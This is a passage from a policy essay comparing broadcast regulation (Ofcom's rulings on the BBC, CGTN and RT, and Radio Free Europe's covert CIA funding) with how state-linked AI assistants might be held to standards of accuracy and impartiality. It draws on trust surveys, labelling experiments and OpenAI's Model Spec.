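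Viewers must normally finish the BBC's complaints process before they appeal to Ofcom, but people who say that a programme treated them unfairly or invaded their privacy can go to Ofcom directly (Ofcom, 2017, guidance last updated November 2026). No other broadcaster is allowed to handle complaints first. The foreword to Ofcom's *A Mystery Shopping Exercise of the BBC First Complaints Process* (2024) calls this arrangement a "unique and material advantage".

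Ofcom first decides whether the complaint raises a substantial issue under its Code. If so, it investigates and publishes its decision. It can order the BBC to put a breach right, and can fine it up to £250,000 for serious or repeated breaches. It can also investigate when nobody has complained. In October 2025 it ruled that a BBC documentary about children in Gaza had seriously misled viewers by not disclosing that its young narrator's father was an official in the Hamas-run government. Ofcom ordered the BBC to broadcast a statement of the findings.

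Until 2026 Ofcom had no routine way to check complaints that viewers dropped after the BBC's final ruling. Under a procedure that Ofcom (2026) set out in July, it will review a random 25 per cent of those rulings in the first year to assess whether the BBC decided the complaints properly. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published in November, also extends content standards to the BBC's websites, apps and social media accounts for British audiences.

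Ofcom, however, has no power over the World Service, the one part of the BBC that receives a Foreign Office grant. The service therefore has no outside regulator for its content, and a listener in Nairobi who thinks its coverage is too favourable to the British government cannot appeal to anyone outside the BBC.

### What due impartiality requires

Under rule 5.1 of the Code, broadcasters must report news with due accuracy and present it with due impartiality. Rule 5.12 adds that coverage of major political controversies must include "an appropriately wide range of significant views" and give each its due weight. Broadcasters may do this within one programme or across several clearly linked ones. They must not misrepresent views or facts.

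Ofcom's *Notice of a decision under section 3(3) of the Broadcasting Act 1990* explains that how much impartiality is "due" depends on the topic, the type of programme and channel, what the audience is likely to expect and how clearly the broadcaster signals its approach. The standard is strictest for news, and stricter for a war than for a minor dispute. A bulletin could spend two minutes on auditors' evidence and ten seconds on a minister's denial and still comply if the evidence was strong and the denial brief, but leaving out the denial would probably be a breach.

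RT challenged these rules in court and lost in 2020, then lost again on appeal in 2021. The judges accepted that the rules restrict a broadcaster's freedom of expression, but held that they protect viewers' right to hear the relevant viewpoints, because broadcasting has particular "immediacy and impact". The judges did not have to consider AI assistants, which answer one person at a time.

### The *Panorama* edit

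On 28 October 2024, a week before the American presidential election, the BBC's *Panorama* showed *Trump: A Second Chance?*, a documentary that October Films had made for the programme. A 12-second clip joined two passages that Donald Trump had spoken almost an hour apart in his speech on 6 January 2021, before the attack on the Capitol. In the clip, he seemed to tell supporters in one continuous statement to walk to the Capitol and "fight like hell". The film left out his call for peaceful protest.

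The BBC's editorial standards committee discussed the edit in January and May 2025, long before the public learned of the problem, but published no correction. Samir Shah, the BBC's chair, later said the BBC had treated it as part of a wider review of election coverage because the programme had attracted little audience feedback. Michael Prescott, a former outside adviser to the committee, criticised the edit in a memo to the BBC's board that also made other complaints, including alleged bias in BBC Arabic's reporting on Gaza. The *Daily Telegraph* began publishing the leaked memo on 3 November 2025. Six days later Tim Davie, the director general, and Deborah Turness, the head of BBC News, resigned. Shah apologised the next day for an "error of judgement".

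The fault was weak editing, then a weak response from managers who had been warned. No evidence has emerged that any government asked for the edit. Some politicians and BBC staff suspected a political motive behind the crisis that followed, and pointed to Robbie Gibb, a former Conservative communications chief whom Boris Johnson's government had appointed to the BBC board. Gibb rejected the claim, and Prescott told MPs he did not consider the BBC institutionally biased.

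Trump sued the BBC for $10 billion in a Florida federal court in December 2025. On 10 November 2026 Judge Jeffrey Kuntz dismissed a claim under Florida's law on unfair business practices but allowed the defamation claim to continue, without deciding whether it was right (Associated Press, *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed*, 2026). In Kuntz's view, the BBC's edit of Trump's speech amounted to "creating something different than what was stated in the speech" (Reed, *Judge rebukes Trump lawyers for deposition caveat in BBC lawsuit*, 2026).

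Because Trump is a public figure, he must show that the BBC knew the clip was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The BBC answers that it was condensing a long speech for a British audience, that the film was not available in the United States and that Trump later won Florida by 13 points. Trump's lawyers say that Floridians could watch the film through a streaming service or by disguising their location. In early December Trump had still not given evidence. Judge Kuntz ordered him to do so by 22 January "if this lawsuit is to continue" and summoned both sides' lawyers to a hearing on 15 December. Lawless (2026) reports in *Trump's lawsuit against the BBC will to go to trial in 2027* that an earlier judge had provisionally set the trial for 15 February 2027.

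A charter or firewall that restrains a broadcaster's own government does not protect the broadcaster from a lawsuit by a foreign president. The case may discourage other organisations from admitting mistakes quickly, because the judge mentioned the BBC's apology in his ruling.

### Deutsche Welle's Arabic service and NHK's Chinese radio

At the end of November 2021, the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that people working for Deutsche Welle's Arabic service had published antisemitic remarks on social media or in other outlets, in some cases years earlier. Deutsche Welle suspended several of them and commissioned an outside inquiry led by the former justice minister Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger and the psychologist Ahmad Mansour. In February 2022 the inquiry reported no structural antisemitism in the service, but it confirmed individual cases and identified further suspected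 ones. Deutsche Welle moved to dismiss five people, and the head of the Arabic service stepped down.

Staff were at fault here, and managers had checked too little when hiring and supervising them. The German government had not asked for the posts, which contradicted its policy. But Deutsche Welle also made mistakes in its response. In 2022 labour courts ruled that it had unlawfully dismissed two of the journalists, Maram Salem and Farah Maraqa. It also added support for Israel's right to exist to its code of conduct. Most Germans would find that uncontroversial, but it is also the government's position, and a reporter may wonder how much criticism of Israel the code allows.

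On 19 August 2024, a Chinese announcer reading the news live on NHK's Chinese-language radio service departed from the script for about 20 seconds. He said the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, were Chinese territory. He then switched to English and told listeners not to forget the Nanjing massacre, the women whom Japan's wartime army had forced into sexual slavery, or Unit 731, which experimented on prisoners. He had worked for NHK through an affiliated company for more than twenty years.

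NHK ended his contract, apologised on air and sued him. In September its own investigation criticised its controls, the board member responsible for international broadcasting resigned, and other executives gave up part of their pay. NHK stopped reading the bulletins live and planned to use computer-generated voices.

One man caused the breach, but weak editing allowed it because nobody in the studio cut him off. No public evidence shows that the Chinese government told him to do it, and Japan's government did not. But Japan's communications ministry both regulates broadcasters and asks NHK to make programmes for foreign audiences. A ministry with both jobs can use a real mistake to justify demanding more say over content, and nobody outside the government is in a position to judge whether the demand is proportionate.

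### Who controlled CGTN

Ofcom revoked the British licence of the Chinese channel CGTN on 4 February 2021. To establish who can be held responsible for a service, British law requires the licence holder to be whoever has general control over which programmes the service contains, and bars bodies whose aims are mainly political from holding a licence or controlling a licence holder.

Star China Media held CGTN's UK broadcasting licence. In February 2020 the campaign group Safeguard Defenders complained to Ofcom that the Chinese Communist Party ultimately controlled the channel. Ofcom asked who chose the programmes and learned that Star China Media only distributed a channel that others had put together. CGTN's parent company accepted this and applied to take over the licence.

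Ofcom's *Notice of revocation of Licence Number TLCS000575* then traces CGTN's ownership. The state broadcaster CCTV owned all the shares in CGTN's parent company and was becoming part of China Media Group, which the party's Publicity Department supervises. CGTN replied that an editorial board made its decisions independently, and compared CCTV to the BBC and NHK. Ofcom answered that even genuine independence would make no difference, because the law disqualifies any company that a political body controls, however rarely that body interferes. The board had no separate legal existence, and Ofcom thought that CGTN's parent or CCTV controlled it. During the inquiry, CGTN changed its website twice, eventually removing a description of its place in China Media Group.

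Ofcom had made a similar decision in 2012, when it revoked the licence of Iran's Press TV for failing to move editorial control from Tehran to London (Joshi, 2021).

CGTN's programmes had also broken the Code, but those cases did not affect the revocation, according to a legal summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory. In a separate decision, *Sanction*, Ofcom fined Star China Media £125,000 because five programmes about the 2019 Hong Kong protests had not been duly impartial. The company argued that its small audience knew to expect a Chinese perspective. Ofcom's *Decisions* shows that the company also had to pay £100,000 over a report that used Chinese police footage of a man the police accused of soliciting prostitutes.

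### RT's record and the Russian law

RT's case was harder because Ofcom did not object to state funding in itself. Ofcom reasoned that if it always treated a government's conduct as decisive, many state-funded channels would lose their licences and British viewers would have access to fewer viewpoints. RT had told Ofcom in 2021 that Russian law prohibited the state from interfering in the channel's editorial policy.

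Ofcom recorded 15 breaches of its Code by RT between 2012 and 2017, eight of them concerning accuracy or impartiality. In 2018 it found seven more, all about impartiality, in programmes on subjects such as the war in Syria and the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury. It fined RT £200,000. RT then went almost four years without a breach.

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and within two weeks Ofcom had opened 29 investigations into RT's coverage. A new Russian law threatened up to 15 years in prison for spreading "false" information about the army, and the Russian authorities reportedly considered it false to call the invasion a war. Ofcom concluded that a Russian broadcaster could not both obey that law and report the war impartially. On 18 March it decided that RT's owner was no longer "fit and proper" to hold a licence.

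Ofcom had not finished any of the 29 investigations. It later found a breach in all 29. This supports its prediction, although Ofcom made both the prediction and the findings. RT had asked for more time and for British lawyers, and Ofcom gave it one week from the first notice to respond. The hurry is hard to justify on practical grounds, since EU sanctions had already taken the channel off British screens.

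### Revocation as censorship

RT called Ofcom "a tool of the government", according to BBC News' *Russia Today*. The accusation has some basis, since ministers appoint Ofcom's chair and the culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, had written to Ofcom about RT the day before the invasion. Ofcom itself described revoking RT's licence as a "major interference with freedom of expression", and viewers lost a channel that showed them how the Russian state wanted the world to see the war.

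Ofcom's procedure still differs from a censor's. Ofcom applied rules that Parliament had passed long before, published its reasons and had to answer to courts that RT had already used. It gave CGTN about ten months to resolve the problems with its licence. It also said that channels may defend or attack a government if they follow the Code. These are good reasons to trust the CGTN decision, which depended on share ownership and on documents that anyone can read. The RT decision depended more on Ofcom's judgement of what the channel would do next.

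Retaliation is the more practical objection. On the day Ofcom revoked CGTN's licence, Beijing officially complained about the BBC's Covid coverage, according to Shine's *UK broadcast regulator revokes licence of CGTN*. A week later China banned BBC World News, saying it had broken rules requiring truthful and fair reporting, and Hong Kong's public broadcaster stopped relaying the World Service. The ban had little effect on mainland viewers, because the channel was available mostly in hotels and foreigners' compounds, but losing the relay affected Hong Kong's listeners more. In February 2022 Russia closed Deutsche Welle's Moscow office the day after German regulators banned RT's German channel.

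A regulator can reduce this risk by using milder penalties first. A fine, or an order to broadcast the findings, leaves the channel on the air and tells its viewers what was wrong. A country that distrusts a foreign state's AI assistant could publish test results or require a notice about who controls the assistant before considering a ban. Milder penalties would not have solved the CGTN problem, though, because those running the channel could not lawfully hold its licence.

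### Independence and accuracy as separate duties

The *Panorama* team was free to decide how to present Trump's speech, but it misled viewers. RT depended on the Russian state throughout the four years in which Ofcom found nothing wrong with its programmes. Safeguards against government control are therefore weak evidence that a broadcaster will report accurately, and a good record on accuracy does not reliably show how it will act when its government goes to war.

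The law on CGTN dealt with control and content separately. The company's share ownership and appointments determined whether it could hold a licence, and it was fined for its programmes. An AI assistant would need a similar division. Its founders could protect it from ministers through legislation, its funding and the way its managers are chosen. To keep it accurate, they would need published standards, tests, and someone with the power to order corrections.

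Combining the two duties in one office is cheaper, but an official who can order corrections to political answers can also order the assistant to "correct" an answer that embarrasses the minister. In 2020, Voice of America's political appointees similarly investigated journalists for bias. The accuracy regulator must be independent of the government, and its orders should be public.

### Complaints about private answers

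Ofcom's guidance requires licence holders to keep recordings of their programmes. Because an assistant's answers differ by user, the equivalent for an assistant would be a record of each answer, with the question, the earlier conversation, the time, the model version, the system prompt and any search results the model used. A screenshot contains only some of this and is easy to fake.

Keeping records of users' conversations creates a danger that broadcasters do not face, because a list of citizens' political questions would be valuable to the government behind the assistant. Each user could instead keep the full record, digitally signed to prove it is genuine, and hand it over only when making a complaint. The complaints body should receive it, rather than the ministry.

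The body would then have to check whether the answer was typical. It could put the question about the flood-relief contracts to the same version a thousand times, in different wordings and languages. If the audit is missing from three answers, the user got a rare error, but if it is missing from 600, something is wrong in the training, the sources or the instructions, and the body would need access to all of them to find out which. It should rule on how often the audit is omitted and not on the number of complaints, because a party can easily organise complaints.

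A regulator that waited for complaints would miss most errors. Millions of people could have watched the *Panorama* clip, but the BBC received little feedback until a newspaper published Prescott's memo. A citizen who asks an assistant a question usually does not know the answer, and no rival editor sees the reply. Ofcom's new sample covers only complaints already pursued through the BBC. An assistant's regulator would have to sample answers directly, using its own questions and any conversations that users volunteer. It would also need the right to publish its findings, which Prescott did not have when the BBC took no action on the edit.

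Due impartiality would also need adjusting. A broadcaster may balance one programme with another that is clearly linked to it, but an assistant cannot balance its answer to one user with its answer to another. On a major controversy, each answer would have to give the significant views their due weight, or at least make clear that it covers only part of the dispute.

The BBC can correct a mistake by broadcasting an apology to roughly the audience that saw it. An assistant has no such shared audience, but its operator could notify users who had agreed to be contacted and publish a register of corrected answers for everyone else, stating how often each error occurred and when it stopped. The easiest fix is to make the assistant refuse to discuss the subject, which would end the complaints but leave the regulator no answer to check. The regulator should therefore repeat its test after every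 correction and treat a new refusal as a failure to correct the answer.

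## What audiences trust, and why

A regulator can test whether an assistant's answers about flood-relief contracts are accurate, but most citizens will never read the results. They will decide whether to believe the assistant based on what they know of its makers, their own experience of it and their politics. Trust is the belief that a source is reliable, and trustworthiness is whether the source deserves that belief. Surveys measure only trust, so they can't show whether a widely trusted assistant is misleading people or whether one that few people believe is honest.

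### Trust in British broadcasters

The best comparative figures come from the Digital News Report, an annual online survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford. The 2026 edition covers 48 markets and uses quotas for age, gender and region. Across those markets, 37 per cent of respondents said they could trust most news most of the time. In Britain 30 per cent did, five points fewer than in 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's UK country page (2026).

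Respondents to the survey also rate the individual news brands they have heard of from 0, "not at all trustworthy", to 10, "completely trustworthy", and a score of 6 or more counts as trust. Among Britons, 59 per cent trusted the BBC, and 57 per cent trusted each of two other public service broadcasters, ITV and Channel 4, according to *DNR 2026* (2026), a summary on the trade site Journalism.co.uk. The figure for news in general can be much lower because someone who trusts the BBC may distrust most of the other news they see. The brand percentages also don't distinguish lukewarm trust, a score of 6, from complete trust.

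The 2026 survey took place after the BBC's director general and head of news had left over the *Panorama* affair. Trust in individual brands still changed little, and the Reuters Institute suspects that overall trust fell for other reasons. The stable average could hide some viewers gaining trust while others lost it. People may also have thought one badly edited film was a poor reason to change their minds about an organisation they use every day.

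People can also trust a broadcaster without thinking it is independent. In the BBC survey that Catherine Johnson cited to MPs, fewer than half of respondents believed the BBC was independent. The two surveys used different samples and questions, but together they suggest that some people trust BBC news while doubting the BBC's independence.

### Political control and public opinion

The Reuters Institute's *Do people think public service news is good for their country?* (2026) reports survey answers from 26 markets on whether news from public service broadcasters has "a positive or negative effect on life in your country". On average, 37 per cent said positive, 22 per cent negative and 35 per cent neither. The net score, positive answers minus negative, ranged from +48 in Norway to −23 in Serbia.

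Several countries where politicians control the public broadcaster score badly, as expected if audiences reward independence. Serbia, Slovakia and Italy all have negative scores. Serbia's public broadcaster faced street protests in 2025 over pro-government bias. Slovakia's government replaced its public broadcaster with a new one under rules that critics say give politicians more control. In Italy, governments have changed the leadership of Rai and intervened in its programmes. Across all countries, 71 per cent of people who thought public service news did harm named influence by political and other interests as a reason, far more than chose any other complaint.

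But the pattern is loose. France and Croatia also score below zero, and British views are almost evenly split, although State Media Monitor places the BBC in its most independent category. Differences in general trust in news statistically account for 72 per cent of the variation in scores between countries. Norwegians may approve of their public broadcaster because it is independent, or because they trust most institutions. A single survey cannot separate these explanations, and it does not show how Slovaks felt before their government replaced the broadcaster.

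Opinion also divides along political lines within countries. In Britain, the net score is +18 on the left and −36 on the right. The gap is widest in the United States. Italy is the only country where the left is much more negative than the right. Many people may object to political influence mainly when it seems to favour the other side. Slovakia fits this explanation less well, because the score there is negative across the political spectrum. In Finland, it is positive on both sides, though much higher on the left.

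British government research, *Value of BBC News*, found that the public wanted accuracy and impartiality to remain a key focus of BBC News. People on the left and right can share that wish and still disagree about whether a particular bulletin was impartial. Even people who like public service news often doubt its independence. Sweden, Australia and the United States were the only countries in the Reuters Institute's survey where most of them thought it was free from political and commercial pressure.

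The survey therefore gives some support to the idea that open political control reduces public approval of a broadcaster, but less to the idea that legal independence increases it. It also leaves out most authoritarian countries, where the relationship may be reversed. Surveys in China regularly record high trust in state media, although respondents there have reasons to be careful about what they tell pollsters.

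### What international broadcasters count

Most figures that international broadcasters publish measure reach. USAGM reported about 427 million weekly users for its networks in 2024, including about 361 million for VOA. The BBC World Service's figure is 355 million. The BBC and USAGM each commission the research behind their totals and use those totals to argue for their budgets. Outside survey companies do much of the interviewing, but the broadcasters decide which countries to survey and what counts as use.

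Reach is also a poor measure of trust, because people listen to stations they doubt, if only to learn what a foreign government wants them to think. USAGM asks its weekly users whether they find its news trustworthy, but this leaves out people who stopped listening because they did not trust it.

In the Reuters Institute's survey, 39 per cent of people who use BBC news think public service news is good for Britain, against 14 per cent of those who don't. For Japan's NHK the figures are 52 and 22 per cent. Using a service may make people like it, or people who already like it may choose to use it. Either way, a survey of users alone will overstate public support for the broadcaster.

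VOA's 2024 audience total is a poor guide to its present audience, because the service has since gone from 49 languages to eight. The lawsuits have produced detailed evidence about jobs and budgets, but very little about whether former listeners would believe VOA if it came back.

### Persuasion without independence

A government that cares only about changing minds may not need an independent broadcaster. *Questioning More* (Carter and Carter, 2021) found that exposure to RT made Americans 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to support the United States giving up its role as a cooperative global leader. The effect appeared among supporters of both parties and persisted when the researchers disclosed that the Russian government finances RT.

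RT did not change Americans' opinions of their own domestic politics or of the Russian government. Carter and Carter argue that foreign propaganda works better on beliefs about foreign affairs than on beliefs about conditions at home. People have their own experience of prices and schools, but few can check a claim about American troops abroad.

In *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2023), Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues report a larger experiment in 19 countries on six continents. They analysed more than 20,000 items of Chinese and American state media and chose videos typical of each government's output. In 2022, they divided 6,276 people into four groups. One group watched two Chinese videos, another watched two American ones, a third watched one of each, and the fourth watched two nature videos as a baseline. Everyone then compared the two countries' political and economic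 systems.

| Videos watched | Preferred China's political system | Preferred China's economic system |
|---|---|---|
| Two nature videos | 16% | 30% |
| Two Chinese videos | 54% | 58% |
| One Chinese, one American | 32% | 40% |

The journal version, *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025), describes the result more modestly, reporting that the average respondent went from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one. Both descriptions can be correct, because if many people start just on the American side of the midpoint, a small change of opinion can move them to the Chinese side and sharply raise the percentage who prefer the Chinese model.

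American videos raised support for the American political system by only 8 points. Mazzocco (2023), in *Chinese State Media Abroad*, suggests that the videos had less room to raise support because most people already preferred that system. Many also knew little about China. Of the group that saw only nature videos, 43 per cent thought China had a democratic political system. The Chinese videos had their strongest effect in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America.

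The Diplomat's *China’s Authoritarian Pitch Gains Ground Globally* (2024), an account by one of the researchers, says the Chinese videos were factually accurate but slanted, and clearly labelled with their source. Viewers were therefore persuaded by media they could identify as Chinese. Nobody watched the same videos without labels, so this experiment, unlike Carter and Carter's, cannot measure the effect of disclosure. It also measured opinions immediately after viewing, when an effect is likely to be strongest.

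Two of the same researchers later got the opposite result for Chinese state media. For *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly built a copy of the TikTok app and had more than 8,500 Americans use it for four minutes. Some feeds included clips from Chinese state media, some included clips by pro-China influencers with no open ties to the government, and the rest included neither. A fifth of the participants had to watch every clip, while the others could skip clips as on TikTok.

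Among people who could skip videos, each extra minute of state media lowered their rating of China by about 0.05 on a four-point scale, while each extra minute of influencer videos raised it by about 0.1. None of the videos changed people's willingness to sign a petition about the Tiananmen killings, the experiment's only test of behaviour.

Americans may reject state media because of its source, its content or both. The state clips that did the most damage criticised the United States or displayed Chinese power, while the most persuasive influencers showed off modern cities and electric cars. Incerti and colleagues say their design cannot separate the effect of the messenger from that of the message. Content may also explain much of the difference between their result and that of the 19-country study, which used videos that mostly praised China's achievements.

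### What labels change

Platforms have tried to help viewers by labelling state media. Nassetta and Gross (2020), in *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation*, tested YouTube's notice that the Russian government funds RT "in whole or in part". In their larger experiment, 1,275 Americans watched either a video about birdwatching or an RT clip accusing elite media of inventing stories about Russian election interference. The RT clip appeared with no label, with YouTube's label beneath the video, or with the same words inside the picture for ten seconds before and after the clip.

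Without a label, the RT clip lowered trust in outlets such as CNN and NBC by 5 per cent. YouTube's label reduced that effect, and the label inside the picture removed it. Visibility seems to explain the difference. Of the people who saw the label in the picture, 64 per cent knew that the state funded RT, against 51 per cent of those who saw YouTube's version. In an earlier test, when YouTube's label was pale grey, it did not increase that knowledge. The participants were younger and better educated than Americans in general, so the percentages may not apply to other viewers.

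Twitter's small grey tags had even less effect. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* describes an experiment with 2,555 Americans in May 2022. On a four-point scale, people rated the accuracy of false tweets at 1.92 without a tag and 1.96 with a state-media tag. A fact-check label on the claim itself lowered the rating to 1.73. Depending on the wording, 15 to 31 per cent of people correctly remembered the state-media tag, compared with 52 per cent for the fact-check label.

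A third of the participants said beforehand that they had at least moderate trust in state-affiliated media. Among those who trusted it most, the tag appeared to make false tweets more believable. The researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that "state" sounds official to some people and suspicious to others.

The country named on the label matters too. *Countering State-Controlled Media Propaganda Through Labeling* (Moravec, Collis and Wolczynski, 2024) found that Facebook's labels reduced engagement when users noticed them and disliked the country. For a well-liked country such as Canada, a label might increase engagement. Users seem to respond to the country's name and learn little about how independent the outlet is. YouTube's labels did little to help viewers judge independence, since Voice of America and RT both received one. *Look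 Who's Watching* (2021) compared 8,071 comments from before and after YouTube labelled those two channels and three others, and found that the effect depended on what audiences already preferred.

Even a label that people notice may not protect them for long, because they can remember a claim after they have forgotten who made it. *Effects of state-sponsored political posts on perceived credibility and persuasion* (Shen, Shoenberger and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people at first found political posts from state-controlled media less credible than posts from a non-governmental organisation, but the difference shrank after a delay.

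Data from Twitter itself looks more encouraging. *The Effects of Flagging Propaganda Sources on News Sharing* (2023) examined 49,126 tweets from 30 Chinese media accounts and found that users shared less of the accounts' material after Twitter labelled them. When Twitter dropped the labels in April 2023, likes and reposts for 12 Russian, Chinese and Iranian accounts rose from 2.93 million to 4.98 million in three months, according to NewsGuard's *Misinformation Monitor* (2023). But Twitter had also stopped recommending the accounts it labelled, so some of the fall and later rise in engagement probably came from changes in how many people saw the posts rather than from the labels themselves.

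Labelling is harder for an assistant, because its answer may draw on state text that no longer carries a label when the user reads it. The American models that were trained on scripted Chinese news did not attribute it to the Communist Party. A notice naming the assistant's owner would not reveal that influence, and a notice on a settings page would probably work no better than Twitter's grey tags.

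### Radio Free Europe and the CIA

For two decades the American government hid its funding of Radio Free Europe. The station began broadcasting to Eastern Europe in 1950, under a committee that presented itself as a group of private citizens. Dwight Eisenhower, then a retired general, launched a fundraising campaign called the Crusade for Freedom, which asked Americans to pay for the station. Donations covered a small part of the cost, and the Central Intelligence Agency paid most of the rest. The agency also funded Radio Liberty, which broadcast to the Soviet Union from 1953, and only some of the staff knew where the money came from.

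The CIA funded the stations but did not script every bulletin. The stations employed exiles who knew their countries well, and the historian A. Ross Johnson, a former director of Radio Free Europe, argues that the CIA left them considerable freedom. Their worst failure came during the Hungarian uprising of 1956, when some Hungarian broadcasts gave fighters tactical advice and one encouraged hopes of Western help that never arrived. The stations tightened their editorial controls afterwards. Listeners could not judge how much freedom the editors had, because the US government denied its relationship with the stations.

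American journalists reported on the CIA's links to the stations in 1967, during a wider scandal over its secret funding of student and cultural groups. President Lyndon Johnson's administration ended much of that funding but kept the stations going. In January 1971 Senator Clifford Case publicly described the CIA's role and proposed that Congress fund the stations openly. The CIA stopped funding them that year.

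After the disclosure, the greatest threat to the stations came from Washington. J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wanted them closed as "cold war relics", and in early 1972 a dispute in Congress nearly ended their funding. A presidential commission under Milton Eisenhower recommended keeping them. In 1973 Congress created the Board for International Broadcasting to distribute their public funding and separate them from the rest of the government. The two stations merged in 1976 as Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty.

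There is little evidence that listeners left when they learned of the stations' links to the CIA. The stations' researchers could not run ordinary polls in communist countries, so they interviewed travellers to the West. Travellers were not a typical sample, but the resulting estimates showed large audiences through the 1970s and 1980s, which is consistent with communist governments' continued efforts to jam the signals. Those governments had been calling the stations CIA fronts for years, so the news may have surprised Poles less than Americans. Many listeners could also judge the stations by comparing their reports with events that the local press had left out.

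Secrecy about the government's funding kept listeners and donors from deciding for themselves how far to rely on the stations, and kept Congress as a whole from openly debating how to protect the editors. This is a better objection to secrecy than the claim that it destroys an audience, which the case does not prove. The board that eventually separated the editors from the government became possible only once the government admitted that it was funding the stations.

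### Trust in AI assistants

Few people yet trust AI chatbots for news. In the 2026 survey, 20 per cent of people worldwide did, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), and 6 per cent did in Britain, according to *DNR 2026*. Weekly use of chatbots for news is also low, but it rose worldwide from 7 per cent to 10 per cent in a year. In Britain it was 4 per cent.

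Among people who use chatbots, 44 per cent trust news from them, compared with 17 per cent of non-users. Users may have learned from experience that the answers are good, but they may equally have been more trusting to begin with or have failed to notice mistakes. Many don't check the original source. In 27 markets, 9 per cent of people used chatbots for news, but only 4 per cent of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to it.

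A third of people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a news source is reliable. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free. If a government controlled the assistant, people trying to avoid its influence over newspapers would be relying on that same government to tell them which newspapers to believe.

These figures describe chatbots in general, mainly commercial products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. There is little survey evidence on government-built assistants. Pollsters more often ask whether governments should regulate AI or use it in public services. A 2023 survey of 17 countries by the University of Queensland and KPMG came closer by asking how much confidence people had in various institutions to develop, use and govern AI in the public interest. Universities and research institutions did well, while about a third of people had little or no confidence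 in governments, and commercial companies did about as badly. But people who trust an institution to handle AI may still not believe its assistant's account of a ministerial scandal.

A more useful study would show people the same answer about the flood-relief contracts and randomly tell each person that it came from a ministry, a private company or a public body with legal independence. It should include supporters and opponents of the government, since the broadcasting surveys suggest that the two groups would react differently. It should also give some participants an answer that leaves out the audit. If people trusted that answer as much as the complete one, high trust scores would not show that the assistant was honest.

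## Rules and tests for answering political questions

To judge whether an assistant's political answers are honest, someone has to define what an honest answer contains and check real answers against that definition. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for political answers and measured how closely their models follow them. Public broadcasters have tested several assistants against journalistic standards and found far more to criticise than the companies did.

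### Four ways to answer the flood-relief question

A developer can choose among four policies for questions about the government: refuse, give the official position, balance the main views, or state the evidence and attribute the disputed parts. To compare them on the flood-relief question, suppose the auditors found that the ministry awarded 14 of the 60 contracts without the competitive bidding the law requires. The minister replies that emergency rules allowed this.

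| Policy | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Refuse | I can't discuss political controversies. |
| Give the official position | The ministry acted quickly to help flooded families and followed the emergency rules. |
| Balance the main views | Critics say the ministry mishandled the contracts. The ministry says it acted properly. |
| State the evidence and attribute the disputed parts | Auditors found that 14 of 60 contracts skipped the bidding the law requires. The minister says emergency rules allowed this. The opposition wants the minister to resign. |

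The refusal contains no false statement, but a citizen may take it to mean that the matter is all opinion. It also helps the government more than its critics. Ministers have press officers and airtime to spread their own account, while an audit hurts them only if people hear about it. Even if the assistant refused questions about every party's misconduct, it would mostly protect the party in office, because that party awards the contracts. OpenAI's behaviour specification, the *Model Spec* (2025), describes refusing to discuss a polarising subject as "itself a form of agenda". The assistant could decline to judge whether the minister should resign and still report the audit, which is easier to defend than refusing the whole subject.

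Giving only the official position is the right policy for some questions. A citizen asking for the deadline to claim flood relief needs only the ministry's rule. But when the question is about the ministry's own conduct, this policy makes the answer depend entirely on the ministry's account of itself. Adding "the ministry says" would make the answer more honest, but it would still leave out independent evidence, such as an audit.

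The third answer shows false balance, which means giving two sides similar weight when the evidence mostly supports one. It presents the audit's finding as something "critics say", so the citizen cannot tell that auditors examined the files and counted 14 contracts. A government can easily exploit this policy, because it only has to deny a finding for the assistant to present it as one of two views.

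In August 2017 the BBC's *Today* programme interviewed Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor, about climate change. He wrongly said that average world temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous decade, and the presenter did not correct him. The following year, Ofcom ruled that the programme had broken Ofcom's accuracy rule, and the BBC told its journalists that they did not need to include a climate change denier for their coverage to be impartial.

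Stating the evidence is the best of the four policies for this question because the citizen learns who found what and can look it up. It can still mislead, because somebody has to decide which evidence counts. If the government appoints compliant auditors, their findings will support the minister's position, and the fourth policy will produce much the same answer as the second. The choice of verb also matters, since "the auditors found" is more convincing than "the auditors claim".

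### What the published rules require

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec mostly follows the fourth policy. On factual questions, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should explain the laws and viewpoints without taking a side, but it should clearly call fundamental human rights violations wrong. It should give each view attention in proportion to the evidence for it and to how widely people accept it, which is close to Ofcom's requirement of due weight. However, a government that controls most of the press can make its own account the widely accepted one, so a state-linked assistant would need to put evidence ahead of popular acceptance.

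OpenAI illustrates the rules with sample answers. In one unacceptable reply to a question about Tiananmen Square, the assistant changes the subject. In another, it describes the square's history and celebrations without mentioning the killings of 1989. A test that counted only refusals would pass this second reply.

The rules bind OpenAI's business customers less than they seem to. OpenAI ranks every instruction by authority, and objectivity is a default that a customer or user can override with an explicit instruction. The rule that no topic is off limits has even less authority, so the context of a conversation can be enough to override it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a customer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. In the approved reply, the model argues against affirmative action as if giving its own opinion, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know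 about the instruction.

A ministry that built an assistant on this model could therefore tell it to defend the ministry. Doing so might break OpenAI's usage policies, some of which prohibit deception, but OpenAI would have to discover any violation and enforce the policies. The Model Spec tells the model itself to comply with such customers "without trying to police the truth".

ChatGPT, OpenAI's own product, has more protection. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI repeats its commitment never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. The Model Spec also bars local versions of ChatGPT from overriding its more important rules, with an exception for legal compliance. OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes made because of local laws. A government might therefore get the answers it wants by passing a law that requires them,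 but users should at least find out.

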